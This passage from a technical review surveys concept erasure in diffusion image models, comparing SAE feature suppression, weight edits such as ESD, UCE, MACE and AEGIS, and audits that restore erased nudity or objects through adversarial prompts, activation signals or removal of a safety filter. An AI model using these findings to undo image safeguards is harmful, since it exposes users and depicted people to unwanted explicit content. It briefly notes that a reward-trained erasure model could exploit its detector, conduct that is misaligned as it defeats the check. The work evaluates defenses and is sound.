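*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents SAEParate, which addresses this overlap by training the SAE to give different concepts different patterns of features. Each concept can still use several features.

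For each training image, the method averages the feature strengths over all positions, giving more weight to positions that attend strongly to the concept's words. A contrastive loss then makes these averages more alike for images of the same concept and less alike for images of different concepts. The method also adds a layer to the encoder, because a standard SAE encoder is too simple to separate the patterns well. In a smaller test on objects, the contrastive loss raised removal accuracy from 58% to 84%, and adding the extra layer as well raised it to 96%. The extra layer without the contrastive loss lowered accuracy from 58% to 48%.

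The benefit is greatest when the target is one object in one style, such as cartoon dogs. A precise method should leave the model able to draw cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles. The table shows how often each method removed the target and preserved these related images.

| Method | Target removed | Other objects in the same style kept | Same object in other styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% |
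| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% |

Kim and colleagues adapted SAEmnesia, which was not designed for this task, by giving each combination its own feature. SAEParate had the advantage of training on labeled examples of the combinations it would have to remove, with extra weight on pairs that share only the object or only the style. The results show that an SAE can learn fine distinctions specified beforehand, but they are weaker evidence about combinations that nobody anticipated.

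SAEParate also uses much smaller multipliers for whole objects. For 18 of the 20 objects, the multiplier is between −0.1 and −1, and the method suppresses at most four features. But a smaller multiplier does not necessarily change the activation less, because the formula also multiplies by the feature's average strength, which differs between SAEs. Multipliers for combinations of object and style are larger, often between −5 and −11.

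### Steering the text embedding

An SAE can also work on the prompt before the denoising network receives it. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained one on activations from the tenth of the 12 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. To suppress nudity, they run a list of words such as "naked" and "topless" through the text encoder and the SAE, then add a negative multiple of the result to the user's prompt:

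$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\, z(c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt's representation, $z(c)$ holds the feature strengths for the list of words and $\lambda$ is usually −0.5. The method uses whichever features the words activate, without scoring or selecting individual ones, and it makes the same change whether or not the prompt relates to nudity. This is close to steering along a fixed concept direction that the SAE has filtered.

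Suppressing SAE features reduced the share of I2P images with detected nudity from 17.8% to 0.36%. An ordinary negative prompt reduced it to 0.74%, so the SAE's advantage over a much simpler method was small in absolute terms. The comparison also favors the SAE, because the team trained it on the I2P prompts and chose its layer, size and strength using results on the same set.

The damage to harmless images was modest. On ordinary captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 30.8 and FID rose from 16.7 to 18.7. The team also showed 22 people pairs of harmless images, one made with steering and one without. The participants preferred the steered image 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. Steering added 0.14 seconds to the three seconds each image took.

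Kim and Ghadiyaram also show examples on FLUX. The method can work there because it changes only the text representation. An SAE trained on one text encoder can be used with any image model that has the same encoder. But the method can't detect or correct anything the denoising network adds later, and it doesn't show where the concept is in the image.

### Artifacts from negative scaling

Since a classifier can count a ruined image as a successful removal, Cassano and colleagues checked directly for visible damage in *Look But Don't Touch*. They tested four SAEs: SAeUron, their own SAEmnesia, the SDXL Turbo SAE from Surkov and colleagues, and G-SAE, a label-guided design they adapted from language models.

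Suppressing objects with a typical multiplier for each method pushed 27.6% of activation values outside their original distribution with SAeUron, 28.0% with SAEmnesia, 18.8% with G-SAE and 83.7% with the SDXL Turbo SAE. The activation vectors normally have a length of around 100, but some reached 1,000 after suppression. Later layers of the denoising network therefore received inputs unlike those they were trained on.

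The team then had Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, check the finished images. The model flagged an image as having an artifact if the image contained a large patch that clashed with its surroundings, a ghostly silhouette against a flat background, or little besides a single color. Without suppression, it flagged 2% of 1,020 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% from SDXL Turbo. Suppression raised the rate to 57% for SAeUron, 49.8% for SAEmnesia, 43.1% for G-SAE and 61% for the SDXL Turbo SAE.

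Weaker suppression did not solve the problem. In the team's example of removing horses, small multipliers left the horse visible and large ones ruined the picture. G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo SAE also produced artifacts, even though they add a fixed amount of the feature's direction instead of scaling its strength. Cassano and colleagues had already tried to reduce artifacts in the SAEmnesia paper's example images by using a multiplier of −1 and suppressing features only in the last 25 steps.

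Nudity removal had the same problem. When Cassano and colleagues suppressed nudity with SAEmnesia's single feature, 98% of the resulting images had artifacts. Yet SAEmnesia's FID on ordinary captions was 14.7, close to the untreated model's 14.0. FID misses most of the damage because these captions rarely involve nudity. NudeNet also misses it, because it detects no exposed body parts in a gray blur.

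### Replacing patches instead

The same study found that SAE features locate objects well. The maps of active features were scattered in the first steps, when the image was mostly noise, and then tightened around the object. The team therefore kept the features as detectors and replaced the scaling step with patch embedding replacement (PER).

1. Mark every image position where one of the concept's features exceeds its average strength.
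2. Mark the neighboring positions too, because some of the concept spreads beyond the detected area.
3. Replace the activation at each marked position with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same image and at the same step.

For a horse in a field, this might copy activations from the grass and sky into the area where the horse was forming. There is no multiplier to tune, and the copied values stay within the normal range because the model computed them, though they are now in unusual places.

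The table compares the two ways of using each SAE. "Target removed" is the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognized the object.

| SAE | Artifacts, scaling | Artifacts, replacement | Target removed, scaling | Target removed, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
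| SDXL Turbo SAE | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

For SAeUron and SAEmnesia, replacement removed the target slightly less often but produced far fewer artifacts. G-SAE improved on both measures. The low artifact rate on SDXL Turbo is less impressive, because the object was still recognizable in about 86% of the images.

Replacement also caused less damage to images that should have stayed the same. When the prompt asked for an object other than the one removed, FID fell from 50.6 to 34.9 for SAeUron and from 40.8 to 33.4 for SAEmnesia.

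People found artifacts in SAEmnesia's images more often than Qwen2-VL detected them. Eighteen annotators judged 150 images, and a majority found artifacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images, 10.0% of those made with replacement and none of the untreated ones. Qwen2-VL's rates for the same images were 39.5%, 14.0% and 10.0%, so the automatic rates for scaling in the table may be too low.

In a second study, 26 people compared 47 pairs of images and made 1,183 judgments. They preferred replacement in 885 and SAEmnesia's scaling in 42. The other 256 were ties, and in 231 of these, about a fifth of all judgments, the rater thought both images were bad.

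The improvement varied greatly between objects. With SAeUron's features, replacement cut artifacts from 98.0% to 3.9% of bird images, from 74.5% to 5.9% of bear images and from 88.2% to 27.5% of cat images. It barely helped with dogs (56.9% to 52.9%) and did not help with humans (31.4% before and after). Cassano and colleagues found similar variation with SAEmnesia and attributed it to how well the SAE detects each object, not to the objects themselves. If the features mark the wrong positions, replacement changes the wrong part of the image.

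Removal also depends on marking enough of the image. Using SAeUron's features, the team removed the target from 85% of images when they marked the immediately neighboring positions too, but from only 49% when they didn't. Copying activations from the nearest unmarked position worked worse than copying them from a random one, perhaps because nearby activations still contain part of the object.

On I2P, replacement reduced SAEmnesia's nudity detections from 47 to 27 with one feature and from 9 to 7 with two. With SAeUron's features, detections rose slightly, from 18 to 21. For the one-feature version of SAEmnesia, replacement also reduced the share of images with artifacts from 98% to 39.7%, which is probably still too high for a commercial service.

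### Whether SAE features are better detectors than controls

Cassano and colleagues conclude that a feature that identifies a concept is not necessarily a good way to control it. Their evidence is strong for objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, since they compared scaling and replacement using the same detector and changed only the removal step. It is less clear that the features themselves cause the artifacts, because the study did not test an equally effective push along an ordinary concept direction. Such a push might produce just as many artifacts, in which case the problem would be strong steering in general rather than SAEs.

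The best evidence that SAE features can work as controls comes from artistic styles. SAeUron removed the target style in 95.8% of images with one feature and a multiplier of only −1, and classifiers still recognized over 99% of other styles and objects. When Cywiński and Deja also strengthened style features during generation from an empty prompt, the images took on the matching style, so the features affect what the model draws. The artifact study covered objects and nudity, so its conclusion may not apply to styles. Patch replacement is also poorly suited to styles, because a style usually covers the whole image and leaves no unaffected positions to copy from.

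The way these methods select features may explain part of the gap. SAeUron scores features by when they are active, not by whether changing them changes the image. In FLUX, Mazur and colleagues destroyed the object less often when they chose features by their traced effect instead of their activity, although they didn't try to remove harmful content. To test whether selection matters in SAeUron too, researchers could rank its features by how much a small change to each one reduces the target in finished images, then measure the artifacts again.

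Better training may narrow the gap too. SAEParate removes objects with few features and small multipliers, and it leaves closely related images recognizable. But its benchmark scores come from classifiers, so they aren't enough to tell whether the artifacts are gone. Raters in Kim and Ghadiyaram's study split evenly, which is more direct evidence about image quality, but they judged harmless images with no nudity to remove.

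With the SAEs tested so far, operators have good reason to use the features to detect objects and nudity but to remove them some other way. Styles are an exception, since mildly scaling a single feature seems to work. Detection also sometimes fails, as the results for dogs and humans show, so operators should check the maps for each concept first.

SAeUron adds only about 2% to the time it takes to generate an image. But it runs as separate code that anyone with a copy of the model could remove, so Cywiński and Deja consider it practical only where users have no direct access to the model.

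## Editing the weights so that the removal stays in the model

Anyone who downloads a model can leave out safeguards that run as separate code. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blacked out unsafe images, and a tutorial from August 2022 described how to remove it "in 5 seconds". A company that releases weights therefore has to change the weights themselves.

Later methods for removing a concept by editing the weights largely follow two from 2023, ESD and UCE. ESD retrains the model, and UCE calculates new weights directly. Researchers still use both as baselines, for example in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). Such edits can remove a named artist or celebrity quite precisely. Nudity is harder to remove because it can appear even when the prompt doesn't name it.

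### ESD

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the images that the edited model should produce. An image $x$ should become rarer the more clearly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the original weights, $\theta$ the edited weights and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model produces two images equally often, and the first has a 90% chance of counting as nudity and the second a 10% chance. With $\eta = 1$, the edited model produces the first image one-ninth as often as the second.

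By Bayes' rule, $P(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid c)/P(x)$. Substituting this and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\left(\nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x\mid c) - \nabla\log P_{\theta^*}(x)\right)$$

A diffusion model's noise predictions are scaled estimates of these gradients, so the same formula works for the predictions. It becomes the training target:

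$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z,c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z,c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the noisy latent, $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ is the original model's prediction and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ is the edited model's. The part in square brackets is what the prompt adds to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this difference, whereas ESD subtracts it. If the original model predicts 0.5 at some position without a prompt and 0.8 for "nudity", the target with $\eta = 1$ is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$.

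Training needs the name of the concept but no images. At each of 1,000 training steps, the edited model partly generates an image from the prompt "nudity". A frozen copy of the original model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and training moves the edited model's prediction toward a target computed from those two. Afterwards the edited model steers away from nudity by itself.

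Gandikota and colleagues offer two versions of ESD. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the concept's name is in the prompt. ESD-u retrains all the other layers of the U-Net and suppresses the concept regardless of the prompt. They recommend ESD-x to remove artists' styles and ESD-u to remove nudity.

Thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a particular artist had made an image. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21. ESD-x lowered the average to 1.12, compared with 2.22 for a negative prompt. On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134.

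Raising the erasure strength $\eta$ from 1 to 3 and then to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 88% and 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects also grew, from 7% to 14% and 34%. ESD-u removed some objects only partly. After it erased churches, a classifier still recognized a church in 54% of the images, because ESD-u had removed the crosses but left the buildings.

### UCE

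In a U-Net's cross-attention layer, a text embedding $c$ becomes a key $W_k c$ and a value $W_v c$. Both are simple matrix multiplications, so it is possible to solve for a matrix that gives the desired outputs instead of training one. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, minimize

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

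The first sum covers the concepts to erase, $E$. It pulls the output for each one toward $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$, the original output for a replacement $c_i^*$. For nudity, the replacement is a blank prompt, and for an artist it is a general word such as "art". The second sum covers the concepts to preserve, $P$, and penalizes any change in their outputs.

The objective is quadratic in $W$, so it has its minimum where the derivative is zero. Rearranging that condition gives

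$$W = \left(\sum_{c_i\in E} v_i^* c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j\in P} W^{\text{old}}c_j c_j^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_{c_i\in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \sum_{c_j\in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The first bracket pairs each embedding with the output it should produce. The second bracket, which the formula inverts, corrects for overlap between embeddings, since changing the output for one also affects the outputs for similar ones. The inverse exists only if the embeddings span the embedding space, so the team adds one preservation term for each coordinate.

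A made-up example shows how overlap between concepts limits precision. Suppose a layer outputs a single number, the amount of bare skin, and its original matrix is $W^{\text{old}} = (2, 1)$. "Nudity" has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and gives 2, "person" is $(0, 1)$ and gives 1, and a blank prompt gives 0. Without the extra terms, erasing "nudity" and preserving "person" produces $W = (0, 1)$, which meets both goals exactly. But the output for "swimmer", at $(0.6, 0.8)$, falls from 2 to 0.8 because "swimmer" was not on the list of concepts to preserve.

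Adding "swimmer" to the preserved concepts changes the solution to $(0.36, 1.48)$. "Swimmer" now gives 1.4, closer to its original 2, but "nudity" gives 0.36 instead of 0, and "person" rises to 1.48. No single matrix can meet all three targets exactly, so the formula spreads the error among them.

UCE takes less than a minute, and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) notes that it needs no image generation or training. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten objects one at a time, a classifier still recognized the erased object in 2.6% of UCE's images on average, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. With UCE, the classifier recognized the other objects in 79.8% of images, about the same as with the original model, compared with 63.2% for ESD-u.

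### MACE

UCE can process many concepts in one calculation, but the damage grows with the number of concepts. Gandikota and colleagues found that the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 31.3 to 30.1 after they erased 100 artists and to 21.1 after they erased 500.

The list of preserved concepts seems to matter a great deal. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used UCE to erase 100 artists, and the CLIP score fell to 19.2. Their test had only 100 artists to retain, while Gandikota and colleagues had preserved the other 900 artists in a set of 1,000. In a separate experiment, Gandikota and colleagues had to preserve at least 500 artists to protect unlisted ones, even when they erased only ten.

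MACE is designed to remove large numbers of concepts, and it also addresses a gap in UCE. A text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the embeddings of the words around "puppy" carry some of its meaning. Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt token, and the model still drew a puppy. MACE addresses this in three stages.

1. A formula like UCE's changes the keys and values of the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, the other words get the keys and values they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead. The keys and values of "airplane" itself stay the same at this stage.
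2. For each concept, the team generates eight images, outlines the object and trains a LoRA adapter to reduce the attention from that area to the concept's name. Training concentrates on the later denoising steps, when a general face becomes a particular person, so that erasing one Paul does not affect the others.
3. A second formula combines the adapters by finding a single matrix that matches each adapter's output for its own concept.

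Lu and colleagues used this approach to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A face classifier then recognized the erased celebrities in 4.3% of images, down from 96.5%, and 100 other celebrities in 84.6%, down from 93.9%. Combining the adapters with a simple weighted average, without the focus on late steps, lowered recognition of the erased celebrities to 0.1% but also lowered recognition of the others to 32.2%.

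The table shows the team's results for erasing nudity and for erasing ten everyday objects one at a time. "Explicit" is the number of NudeNet detections of female breasts, genitals and buttocks on I2P. The last three columns show how often a classifier recognized the requested object.

| Method | All nudity detections | Explicit | Erased object | Synonyms of erased object | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
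| Untreated | 743 | 320 | 98.6% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| ESD-x | 315 | 126 | 26.9% | 31.6% | 97.3% |
| UCE | 182 | 51 | 13.5% | 23.2% | 98.5% |
| ESD-u | 123 | 34 | 18.3% | 16.3% | 86.8% |
| MACE | 111 | 27 | 8.5% | 10.5% | 97.4% |

MACE clearly leads on objects, especially for synonyms. Its lead over ESD-u on nudity is small, and may be partly because it erases four terms ("nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual") while ESD's standard setup erases one. After the nudity edit, MACE had the lowest CLIP score of the seven methods compared on ordinary captions, 29.4 against 31.3 for the untreated model.

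MACE's performance declined as the number of celebrities to remove grew from 10 to 100, so it may not be able to handle thousands. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) adds that training an adapter for every concept takes a lot of compute.

### Editing only the layers that matter

UCE and MACE change only keys and values, mainly because these are easy to edit. Basu and colleagues instead use their map of the U-Net to choose where to edit. Their method, LocoEdit, changes the keys and values only in the layers that LocoGen finds. Its objective is

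$$\sum_i \lVert Wc_i - W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W - W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same as UCE's. The second penalizes any change to the matrix, so there is no list of concepts to preserve.

LocoEdit removed styles about as well as earlier methods but objects slightly less well, often changing only an object's distinctive features. This is enough to turn Snoopy into an ordinary dog, but it would be a poor result for a weapon. The edits had little effect on ordinary prompts, whose CLIP score was 30.04 before editing, 29.99 after a style edit and 29.40 after an object edit.

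LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd, where it produced images that made no sense. The method changes the output for the last token of the concept's name. In CLIP, each token draws only on earlier ones, so the last token summarizes the name. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder lets tokens draw on later ones too, which spreads the concept over the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX also use T5, so a similar edit could miss part of a concept in those models.

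Basu and colleagues say that editing only the located layers works better than editing all of them, but their evidence is a set of example images in which editing all the layers sometimes produced the wrong object or person. The human evaluation of LocoGen's layers is also weaker than its 92.6% success rate suggests, because every rating above the lowest on a five-point scale counted as a success. For style, people gave a 4 or 5 in only 37.5% of cases.

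The two versions of ESD provide better evidence, although the results depend on the concept. Editing only cross-attention kept other objects almost intact (97.3% recognized, against 86.8% for ESD-u), but it left nearly four times as many explicit detections and about twice as many recognizable synonyms as ESD-u did. The two versions differ in both the kind of layer and the number of weights edited, so we can't tell which made the difference. A fairer test would apply one method to the located layers and to the same number of randomly chosen layers.

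Other methods, such as SalUn, choose individual weights to edit instead of whole layers. SalUn was precise when removing objects but not when removing nudity, so choosing weights carefully does not guarantee a precise result.

Pruning methods set weights or neurons to zero. ConceptPrune, a baseline in *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024), does this without retraining. Basu and colleagues switched off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the located layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off more neurons removed more of an artist's style but lowered image quality, probably because those neurons also serve other purposes. *Empty SPACE* (2026) combines pruning with UCE, repeating the calculation until most entries of the edited matrices are zero.

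A small edit is often enough to remove a named style, and it does less harm than a broader one. The evidence favors broader changes for removing nudity. The experiments on memorized images also favor broader changes, since pruning a few neurons stopped the captions from producing the images but left the images recoverable.

### Diffusion transformers

UCE, MACE and ESD-x all edit cross-attention, which FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 don't have. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 because of the model's different sampling process. This seems too strong, since ESD's target needs only a prediction with the prompt and one without it. Stable Diffusion 3 can make both, although it predicts velocity instead of noise. The choice of which weights to retrain is at least as likely to be the problem.

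EraseAnything, the first well-known erasure method for FLUX, uses this velocity version of ESD. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes its design. A second loss reduces attention to the concept's name, which replaces the control older methods had through cross-attention. Training has a lower level that erases the target and an upper level that preserves unrelated concepts. EraseAnything removed fewer than half of the nudity detections on FLUX.1-dev, so moving ESD to the new architecture was not enough to erase nudity.

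Its successors from 2026 change different parts of this design. Z-Erase restricts the edit to text tokens, because Z-Image uses the same weights for text and images. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure as reward optimization, training the model to raise the score of its finished images instead of matching a fixed target at each step. This could catch nudity that can't be traced to any word in the prompt, but a model can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the detector that sets the score. *FlowErase-OPD* is designed to remove several concepts at once. The edited model learns from a teacher model's predictions on images that the edited model has partly generated.

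Editing the text encoder leaves the denoising network unchanged. This approach worked well on FLUX in tests by Farashah and colleagues, and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn, a method that trains against adversarial prompts, resisted them best when it edited the text encoder. But if the model is downloadable, a user can undo the edit by restoring the original CLIP and T5 encoders, which are public.

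### AEGIS

An edit can also fail without tampering if a differently worded prompt brings the concept back. RECE, an extension of UCE, searches for an embedding that still produces the concept after the edit, then erases that embedding too. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* runs RECE for three rounds.

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training on a single word. They compared the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.4 predicts for five related words. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were similar, while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were quite different. Training ESD on "nudity" only slightly changed the predictions for the last three.

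AEGIS therefore learns two embeddings during training, neither of which has to match a real word. The adversarial prompt $c^*$ is the input that makes the edited model respond most like the original did to "nudity". The erasure target $c'$ is meant to lie near the center of the whole group of related words. AEGIS puts both into ESD's formula:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)\right]$$

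Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The model thus learns to steer away from the general concept even when given the most effective prompt found so far. Training updates both embeddings throughout to match the changing model.

To limit the damage, AEGIS keeps the weights close to their original values instead of training on a set of harmless images. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r = \theta - \theta_0$ the distance the weights have already moved. When the next update would carry the weights further in that direction, AEGIS uses

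$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

With $\omega = 1$, this removes the part of the update that points straight away from the original weights. Training starts with a small $\omega$ so that erasure takes priority early on. The team proves that the erasure loss either reaches a minimum or stalls where erasure directly conflicts with staying close to the original weights, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which a U-Net does not have.

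The table shows results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell are automated attacks that search for prompts that bring the concept back, and their columns give the share of attempts that succeeded. STEREO also trains against adversarial prompts.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 | 31.1 |
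| UCE | 93.6% | 79.6% | 33.1% | 17.1 | 30.9 |
| ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 18.2 | 30.2 |
| RECE | 87.3% | 72.5% | 13.4% | 17.6 | 29.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.3 | 29.0 |
| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.3 | 28.6 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 | 28.7 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 | 30.3 |

AEGIS resists all three attacks best, though its lead over SalUn is narrow. The UnlearnDiffAtk percentages are consistent with a set of 142 prompts, which would mean 12 attacks succeeded against AEGIS and 16 against SalUn. The two methods differ much more in image quality, since SalUn doubles the FID and AEGIS barely changes it. AdvUnlearn is at a disadvantage in this comparison because Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net, and AdvUnlearn works best on the text encoder.

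Most of the improvement seems to come from the erasure target. In a separate test, adding it to ESD cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76.1% to 26.1%, and adding it to AdvUnlearn cut the rate from 64.8% to 5.6%. The 5.6% is lower than the 8.5% for AEGIS as a whole, so protecting image quality may slightly weaken resistance to attacks.

Li and colleagues ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, both U-Nets. The formula would also work with velocities, but searching for adversarial embeddings would take more computation on FLUX because of T5's larger output.

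## Testing whether a removed concept stays removed

A model can stop drawing a concept and still be able to draw it, as when memorized images returned after pruning. An audit tests for this by trying other ways to make the edited model draw the erased concept. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, audits have restored most erased objects and often nudity. But some audits give the model so much information about the concept that its return is only weak evidence that the model had kept the ability to draw it.

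### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways that erasure can work. In avoidance, the edit redirects the model when the prompt asks for the concept but leaves intact the knowledge needed to draw it. In destruction, the edit makes images of the concept unlikely whatever the input. Ordinary images don't show which has happened, because a model with dogs erased produces a coherent picture of something else both when asked for a dog and when given a string of random letters.

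The two explanations make different predictions. A model that only avoids dogs should draw one again when something other than the word points to it, such as an unusual text input or a partly finished picture, while a model that has lost the knowledge should not. Destroying the knowledge should also do more damage to other concepts. It should tend to yield the same substitute each time, because the prompt still guides the model toward dogs and the model produces the nearest thing it can draw. Avoidance interferes with that guidance, so the substitutes should vary more.

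Lu and colleagues tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three artists' styles, including two methods not yet covered in this report. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing the target. Task Vector trains it to get better at drawing the target, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept and, in the last column, how often it recognized unrelated concepts.

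| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimized text input | Adversarial prompt | Image begun by the original model | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
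| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

UCE and ESD-x fit avoidance, since the concept almost disappears under ordinary prompts but returns in about two thirds of images with an optimized text input. Gradient ascent is much closer to destruction. It also tended to produce one substitute, while the two versions of ESD produced varied ones. However, it did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognized in only 52% of images after gradient ascent, compared with 75% after UCE.

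A method that passes one test can fail another. RECE resisted adversarial prompts well (7.2%) but not optimized text inputs (58.2%). STEREO kept the concept out of nearly all images when the original model had completed 5 of the 50 denoising steps, but the concept returned in 21.2% of images when it had completed 10. Task Vector resisted the optimized text inputs but could still fill in a recognizable *Starry Night* when part of the painting was hidden.

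The tests also differ in how much information they give the erased model. An image begun by the original model may already contain the outline of a dog, so finishing it requires less knowledge of dogs than drawing one from nothing. Extra noise contains no information about dogs, so a dog that returns in that test is stronger evidence that the model can still draw one. But Lu and colleagues ran the noise test several times for each image and kept the result closest to the target. When Shi and colleagues used a similar test on their own erased models, it restored the concept in 4% of cases with one attempt and 39% with the best of 24. A published recovery rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts is also reported.

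Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some methods don't fit neatly into either category. They did not test nudity or violence, so the table is only indirect evidence about the concepts that matter most for safety.

### SAE-Audit

In November 2026, Shi and colleagues applied one standard test to a wider range of concepts. SAE-Audit takes a signal for a concept from the unedited model's activations and supplies it to the edited model during generation, without changing the prompt or the edited weights. If the concept returns, the edited model can still respond to that signal.

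The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six erasure methods: ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, and the newer SPEED and SDErasure. The 13 concepts were four objects, four artists' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Pairing each concept with each method gave 78 combinations.

An audit makes sense only if the original model draws the concept and the edited model does not. In about a fifth of the candidate images, the edited model still drew the concept without any help, and Shi and colleagues counted these as ordinary failures of erasure. Eleven pairs had too few usable images left, leaving 67 to audit.

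For each pair, the team compared the concept signal with a random signal of matched size, using scenes that had not been used to build either signal. A pair counted as restored if, with the concept signal, detector scores were significantly higher and the share of images with hits was at least 20 percentage points higher.

The concept signal restored detector hits in 40 of the 67 pairs.

| Type of concept | Pairs audited | Pairs restored |
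|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 5 |
| Artists' styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

The concept was restored in 26 of 28 pairs for objects and nudity, compared with 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted concepts. For nudity, the detector found the concept in 48% to 77% of images with the concept signal, depending on the erasure method, and in at most 6% of images with a random signal. All five restored styles are Georges Seurat's. The detector's output for these depended on whether "pointillism" was among the available labels, so it may have been responding to dots of paint rather than to Seurat.

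The results also depend on which weights the erasure method changed. The signal restored 8 of 13 concepts after ESD-x and 9 of 13 after UCE, both of which edit only cross-attention. It restored 5 of 13 after ESD-u, which edits the rest of the U-Net. Cats returned in 74% of images after ESD-x but in 10% after ESD-u. Editing cross-attention may cut the link between a word and an object but leave the layers that draw the object intact, which would explain the difference.

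### How much weight the 40 pairs can bear

Shi and colleagues rightly call the main experiment exploratory. They ran two versions of the audit, which supply the signal in different places. One version restored 22 pairs and the other 37, and the total of 40 counts every pair that either version restored on the same test images. Taking the better of two results biases the total toward recovery, although 37 pairs from one version alone would still be a substantial finding. The team had also seen some test results before it settled parts of the design.

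The detector can register a hit on an image that doesn't show a recognizable object in the requested scene. Of the 40 restored pairs, 31 also passed a test of whether the image still showed the requested scene. Bicycle images often failed because repeated bicycle frames filled the picture and displaced the person in the prompt.

The team then fixed the whole procedure before generating new images for one pair, cats erased with UCE. The signal produced detector hits in 7 of 48 images, compared with 0 of 48 for the random signal. This gain of 14.6 percentage points is below the 20 points that the main experiment required. The new test was harder because it kept every prompt, and the original model drew a detectable cat in only 21 of the 48 images. Even allowing for this, the hit rate was far below the 76% of images in which cats returned after UCE in the main experiment.

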